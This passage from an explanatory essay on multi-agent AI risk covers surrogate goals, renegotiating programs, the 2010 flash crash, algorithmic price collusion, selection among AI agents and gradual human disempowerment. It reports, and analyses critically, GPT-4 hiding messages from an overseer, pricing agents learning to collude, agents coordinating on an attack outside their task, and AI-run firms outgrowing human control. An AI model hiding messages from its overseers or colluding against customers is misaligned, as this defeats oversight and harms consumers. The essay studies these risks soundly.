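No agent made the threats in the experiment, so it didn't test the most important condition, which is whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by 2026. They could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer a smear campaign with advertising of its own, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burnt money would be. The researchers also had to add instructions to correct the models' ordinary behaviour, because in early tests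 some almost never gave in, and even strong models often took pointless threats as seriously as real ones.

### Programs that renegotiate

Principals may have firm expectations about how a game will go, and may want to know whether a safe improvement is in their own interest. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this question for agents that can read each other's programs. Each program computes what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original plans.

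The two agents in the example who insist on different meeting times have three possible slots. The first is worth 3 to Anna and 1 to Ben, the second is worth 1 to Anna and 3 to Ben, and the third is worth 1 to each. Programs that renegotiate could fall back on the third slot instead of missing the meeting, which is worth nothing to either principal.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to accept at least a fallback of this kind. The main assumption is that no player expects others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The fallback guarantees each player the least they could get from any outcome that wastes nothing, which here is 1. Anna's offer doesn't reward Ben for being stubborn, because he would also have got 1 by giving in to her completely.

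But the fallback can still change what people demand. Before, an agent that insisted on its favourite slot risked getting nothing. Now it gets at least 1, the same as if it gave in, and it may get 3. Both agents therefore have a reason to insist every time. If both did, they would always meet in the third slot, for a combined payoff of 2 instead of the 4 they would get in either other slot. The improvement is safe for any fixed pair of plans, but not if the principals make tougher plans because they know about it.

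The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem. One possible rule is that an agent's demand shouldn't depend on whether its rival takes part in the safe improvement. A stricter rule is that the demand should be the same as if the agent had known in advance that the rival would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from every rival satisfies the first rule, but it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the protection of a safe improvement.

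### How often the method applies

The original method can't help Anna and Ben in the game of chicken because they have no spare options. The two countries had options without armies, which could stand in for war because their representatives would never have used them.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for safe improvements in more games by letting agents play a "token game". The agents choose between symbols that have no direct effect, and the principals commit in advance to what they will do in the real game for each combination of symbols. If the principals can also burn money or pay each other, they have more ways to match the original payoffs.

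Payments between Anna and Ben still don't help in their game, because every outcome except the collision already gives them the highest possible total, 6. The paper therefore brings in an outside bettor. If the agents' symbols indicate a collision, the principals instead split the prize peacefully for 3 each, then each pay the bettor 12. Both end up with −9, so their agents have the same reasons to avoid a collision as before. But no value is destroyed, and the principals can sell the right to the combined payment of 24 beforehand.

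If a collision happens one time in 36, a bettor should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for this right, which equals the average value that collisions would have destroyed. The scheme assumes that the bettor can't influence the agents, though a bettor who stands to win 24 has a reason to try. It also assumes that a payment can replace the harm, which would be hard to arrange if the collision were a war.

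Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player, to see how often safe improvements exist. Token games with payments or money burning produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods, and payments helped most. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. Random payoffs may not represent real disputes well, because the parties in real disputes often want the same thing.

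### Why principals might refuse, and what remains if they accept

A safe improvement helps only those who adopt it. Anna may fear that Ben will bargain harder once she has agreed to it. If several improvements are available, the two may fight over which one to use, which would leave them in conflict again.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a mediator that acts for any player who asks it to, and changes the outcome only in ways that leave those players no worse off. With two players, using the mediator is never worse than making the same move alone, but with more players, staying out can sometimes be the better choice.

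Earlier decisions can also rule out a safe improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements, but worries that developers or early systems will make crude commitments first. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If the system couldn't reach anyone during a crisis, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for that situation. But a system that is allowed to change its own values whenever it can't reach its overseers is harder to control, so it might be wiser for people to choose the surrogate goal before deploying the system.

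Even when everyone takes part, the conflict remains. Aliceland and Bobbesia both still want the desert, and one of them may still get all of it. With a surrogate goal, Anna still earns 2 on average by threatening Ben, so she has as much reason to do it as before. Ben still has to leave the market one time in five. To stop the threats, he needs an agent that Anna knows will refuse them, or a law that punishes her for them.

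## Outcomes that no principal chose

Delegated agents can do damage even when nobody is making threats and every agent does what its principal asked. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology textbook. According to Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed it, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually reached about $24 million. At that rate, a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds.

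### Sorting the failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same | Cooperation | Two cars pull over to opposite sides and block an ambulance |
| **Conflict** | Partly different | Cooperation | Two agents insist on different meeting times and miss the meeting |
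| **Collusion** | Usually partly different | Competition | Two sellers' agents keep prices high |

The ambulance example comes from one of their experiments. They trained one language model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

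Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only a group of agents has) and weak security. Private information and commitment problems were discussed earlier as causes of conflict. In the Hugging Face incident, agents coordinated on an attack outside their task, but cascades, unintended collusion and selection can cause harm without open conflict or a disobedient agent.

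### Cascades and the flash crash

In a cascade, each agent's reaction changes the conditions that the others react to, and each step can be small. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how well the model could answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite.

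The best-documented cascade among automated agents took place on 6 May 2010. American share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and securities, traces the fall to a single order. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took price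 into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes.

Under the 9% rule, the program's own sales could lead it to sell more. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers and soon began passing the contracts to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for the worst 14 seconds, in which these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program counted all of this trading as volume, so the 9% rule could allow it to sell about 2,400 more contracts, even though the firms had absorbed only about 200.

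At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, but the pause covered only that market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

Researchers still dispute how much high-frequency traders were to blame. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every regular E-mini transaction on 6 May 2010 and the three days before it. It finds that high-frequency traders' programs followed the same pattern while prices fell as on the earlier days, whereas slower market makers changed theirs. Together, these intermediaries never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 at a steady price. A 2014 version of the paper concludes that high-frequency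 traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of others. On the three earlier days, they made up about 34% of the selling by traders who accepted the best available bid, but 55% of it just before a price drop. The pattern on 6 May was similar.

Others question the role of the big order. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program only placed sell orders and waited for buyers, and never sold at the prices buyers were already offering. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that this was true of only half its orders. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year. So at least one person may have been pushing prices down on purpose,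 though nobody has shown that he intended a crash.

The high-frequency programs behaved normally on 6 May, but that is only a partial defence of them. The market had changed, so behaviour that did no visible harm on 5 May helped to deepen the fall a day later. Testing one of these programs alone on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing wrong.

AI agents could make such events more likely if many run on the same few models. Suppose each of 100 trading agents has a 1% chance per day of misreading the news and selling everything. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more sell on the same day is below one in a million. If they all run on one model, read the same news and make the same mistakes, all 100 sell together about one day in a hundred. Hammond and colleagues suggest forced pauses, limits on how often agents update and a greater variety of models. Pauses make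 agents less useful to principals who use them for speed, and no single principal gains much by pausing alone.

### Sellers' agents that learn not to compete

When Anna and Ben competed on price in the earlier example, each charged 62 and earned 484. If both charged 73, each would earn 544.5, the most each can earn when their prices are equal. But if Ben stayed at 73, Anna could cut her price to 64.75 and earn about 613, so the high price doesn't hold when they set prices only once.

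The higher price can last if they set prices every day. Undercutting gains Anna about 68 on the first day, but if Ben responds by going back to 62, she loses 60.5 each day he stays there. One day of punishment is not quite enough to deter her, but two are. Neither has to propose anything to the other, since a seller only has to notice that price cuts lead to lower profits afterward.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can learn this without being told. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random. It then revises the estimate for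 that price, using the profit it just made and the estimated long-run profit from the new situation. A price cut that earns a good profit at first but leads to a price war therefore ends up with a low estimate.

The researchers measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Two programs typically reached 70% to 90%. In Anna and Ben's market, 85% would mean about 535 each. With three sellers the figure was about 64%, and with four about 56%. To check that the programs hadn't merely failed to learn to compete, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its price in the next round, and over the following rounds both prices returned to roughly their old level.

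The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that changes its prices once a day would take about 1,370 years to complete 500,000 rounds, and one that changes them every minute would take almost a year. A firm could train its program beforehand in a simulated market, but the real rival may behave differently. Abada and Lambin (2023) also question the interpretation of such results. They simulated programs that buy and store a good, and found that outcomes that looked collusive could come from too little experimentation rather than from clever strategy. Customers pay too much in either case, but the remedy differs, because a program that experimented too little might lower its prices if it learned better.

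Language models don't need this training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the resulting policy question as whether modern systems that lack Q-learning's practical drawbacks also collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. Before setting each price, an agent saw recent prices, sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself in earlier rounds. Its instructions were to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the other seller.

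The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. The first told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the second reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but higher with the first. Agents given the first version also wrote more often in their notes about avoiding a price war, which may explain the difference. An owner could choose between such instructions without suspecting that the choice affects what customers pay.

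These experiments are small and artificial. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that existing studies mostly use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, while real firms' agents differ in their models, instructions and information. These differences could matter a great deal. For example, if Ben's instructions reward only today's profit, his agent will take the extra 68 every time, and Anna's agent cannot prevent it. Real markets also have customers who shop around and new sellers who enter when prices are high. But firms may end up with similar agents if they all follow the same blueprint. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites one that Anthropic has published for building shopping and merchant agents with its Claude models.

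Field evidence comes from older software. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020), cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and didn't change if only one did. Better demand forecasting should have helped a lone adopter too, so this pattern suggests that margins rose because competition weakened. However, the researchers couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

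Competition law is badly suited to such cases because it mainly forbids agreements, and two programs that react to each other's prices haven't necessarily made one. Reading the agents' messages may not help, because the agents can coordinate through prices alone. Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which GPT-4, told to hide a message in innocent text, got it past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

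*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises proposals to adapt measures used against human cartels, such as penalties, rewards for whistleblowers, audits and changes to the market's design. To impose a penalty, someone must establish which agent or owner was responsible, but an agent can easily change its identity. A regulator also has to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Changing the market's design avoids some of these problems. Hammond and colleagues mention work by Cartea and colleagues in which allowing only coarser price steps made collusion harder.

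### The agents that grow fastest

Selection works over a longer period. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution by natural selection doesn't require living things. It requires three conditions, which AI agents could meet:

- **Variation.** Agents differ in their models, instructions and habits.
- **Retention.** An agent's copies and successors resemble it.
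- **Differential growth.** Agents with some traits gain more resources, or more copies, than others do.

If all three hold, traits that help agents gain and keep resources become more common, whether or not any principal wanted them to. This differs from the argument that agents will seek resources as a means to almost any goal, because an agent's share can rise without the agent planning for growth or wanting it.

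Suppose that every investment agent earns 7% a year. Most owners withdraw enough to live on, so their funds grow by 5% a year. A few withdraw nothing, so their funds grow by the full 7%. If this second group starts with 1% of the money, the ratio of its holdings to the first group's grows by about 1.9% a year (1.07/1.05). The second group holds half of the total after about 244 years, and 99% after another 244.

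An advantage this small is hardly alarming when money grows as slowly as human savings do. If the same growth rates applied to each month instead of each year, the second group would hold half the money after about 20 years, and if they applied to each week, after less than five. The argument therefore depends on how quickly agents can reinvest, copy themselves or replace one another, and on whether the advantage lasts. A trading strategy that earns 7% when 1% of the money follows it may earn nothing extra when half does, because too many others are using it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Hammond and colleagues recommend studying it in AI agents.

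Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes how selection could work through companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, firms first automate middle management and later their top executives. The most automated firms make deals faster and increasingly trade with one another. Their boards are pleased with the growth, while outsiders find it hard to understand what the firms are doing or object to it. Over time the firms supply each other with everything they need, until their expansion uses up things that people need to live, such as drinking water. Each firm keeps producing and growing without rebelling, and any that slow down lose business to competitors.

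This is a story rather than a forecast, and the shareholders do very little in it. Owners of a profitable company usually want dividends, and a company that pays them grows more slowly. The story requires firms that pay out less to overtake the others before anyone with the power to stop them objects.

### Whether owners and the law can stop it

Owners choose agents, copy the ones they like and shut down the rest. In the investment example, if a regulator or the owners removed just 2% a year from the funds that never pay out, those funds would grow by about 4.9% a year, more slowly than the funds that do pay out. People have bred dogs for obedience for thousands of years, and developers likewise choose and train models to do what users ask.

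But this check works only on traits that owners can see and dislike. If they recognise only one in ten of the funds they want to restrain, taking 2% from those removes 0.2% from the group as a whole, which keeps growing faster than other funds. Owners may also select for such traits themselves, by unknowingly keeping an agent that cheats or by trying to keep up with rivals that use one.

Selection doesn't always favour ruthless agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language models played a game that rewards cooperation, and later generations could inherit successful strategies from earlier ones. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Groups of GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and groups of Gemini agents often fell below 60%. The game was the same for all of them, so the outcome depended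 on the model that selection started with. The experiment had only five runs per model, and newer models may behave differently. Han and colleagues review models of mixed populations in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate can keep cooperation stable, though the benefit depends on how strongly selection acts.

The law provides another check, because software can't own anything. Every account or building an agent uses belongs to a person or organisation that can take it back. As a further safeguard, company law says a British company must have at least one human director, and all directors of a Delaware corporation must be human.

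Ownership matters less if the owner signs whatever the agent proposes, because the agent then controls the resources in practice. The law may also have gaps. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an American limited liability company could lose all its human members and continue under an agreement that leaves decisions to software. Courts might not accept this, and a legislature could forbid it. The legal objection is therefore strong against agents that accumulate property for themselves, but weaker against agents that make their owners rich by a method nobody examines.

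### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people as a whole may not stay in charge even if owners keep both their property and the power to switch off their agents. In its account, economies and governments serve people because people influence them, both deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because firms need workers and customers and states need taxpayers. In the United States, wages have stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

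If agents can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, firms and states no longer need people to do it. People's deliberate influence over firms and states then weakens too, because a strike has no force when nobody needs the strikers' work, and people without wages can buy little.

Suppose that each of 1,000 firms pays one worker 100 a year and could get the same work from agents for 60. A firm that switches saves 40, and its worker's lost spending barely affects its own sales. If all the firms switch, the owners get 40,000 of the 100,000 that the workers used to earn, and the suppliers of models, chips and electricity get the other 60,000. The workers get none, so firms have less reason to make what the workers want. Every agent has done its job, and every owner could still switch off their agents and rehire their worker, but an owner who did so would lose 40 a year and restore only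 one person's income.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people become richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose that spending directed by people starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, while spending directed by AI systems starts at 5 and grows by 10%. After 50 years people spend 269, but their share of total spending has fallen from 95% to 31%. They can buy far more manufactured goods, but they can afford less than a third of anything in fixed supply, such as land, down from nearly all of it.

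The argument also requires that no other institution corrects the economy, as a government could by taxing the owners and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to citizens who contribute nothing, and that rich companies would use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), who followed individual countries over long periods, found no such effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state doesn't depend on taxing its citizens' work. But even an oil state needs people as soldiers, officials and police, and there is no precedent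 for a state that also uses AI agents for those jobs.

### Replies to the argument

The most familiar reply is that people have feared machines for two centuries and found new work each time. Wages kept their share of national income as electricity and computers arrived. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, while AI could take over the complex ones too. The steady share in the past can't settle this, because people could still do things then that machines couldn't. If wages kept their share after agents could do most office work, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

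*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues'. It points out that such accounts assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because data centres need permits, electricity and political support, and millions of people who have lost their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure in one part of society to weaken resistance in the others, but they would have to show that this happens faster than people respond.

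If everyone had a loyal and capable agent of their own, it could also warn them early that they were losing influence and help them organise to resist. This would make the loss easier to notice, but it would not solve the problem of the 1,000 firms, where every owner may understand the result perfectly and still gain by switching. The owners would need a binding agreement or a law, as in the prisoner's dilemma over supervision.

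A more fundamental objection is that if every principal stays in control of their agents, the people who own the most productive agents still decide what the economy makes. Most people may have lost their influence, but to other people rather than to AI. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this possibility but think that much of the power could still pass to AI systems, partly because nobody can closely oversee work done at such scale and speed. That reply requires dropping the assumption that principals stay in control. Another reply, which keeps the assumption, is that even the owners have less choice than they seem to, because an owner who spends heavily on what people want accumulates resources more slowly than one who reinvests everything. But this is the selection argument again, and selection takes centuries or only a few years depending on how fast the resources grow.

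The remedies depend on which version is right. If a few owners hold the power, taxes and competition law are the obvious tools. If competition also constrains the owners, a tax in one country may only move the agents to another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed after developers release their systems, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.
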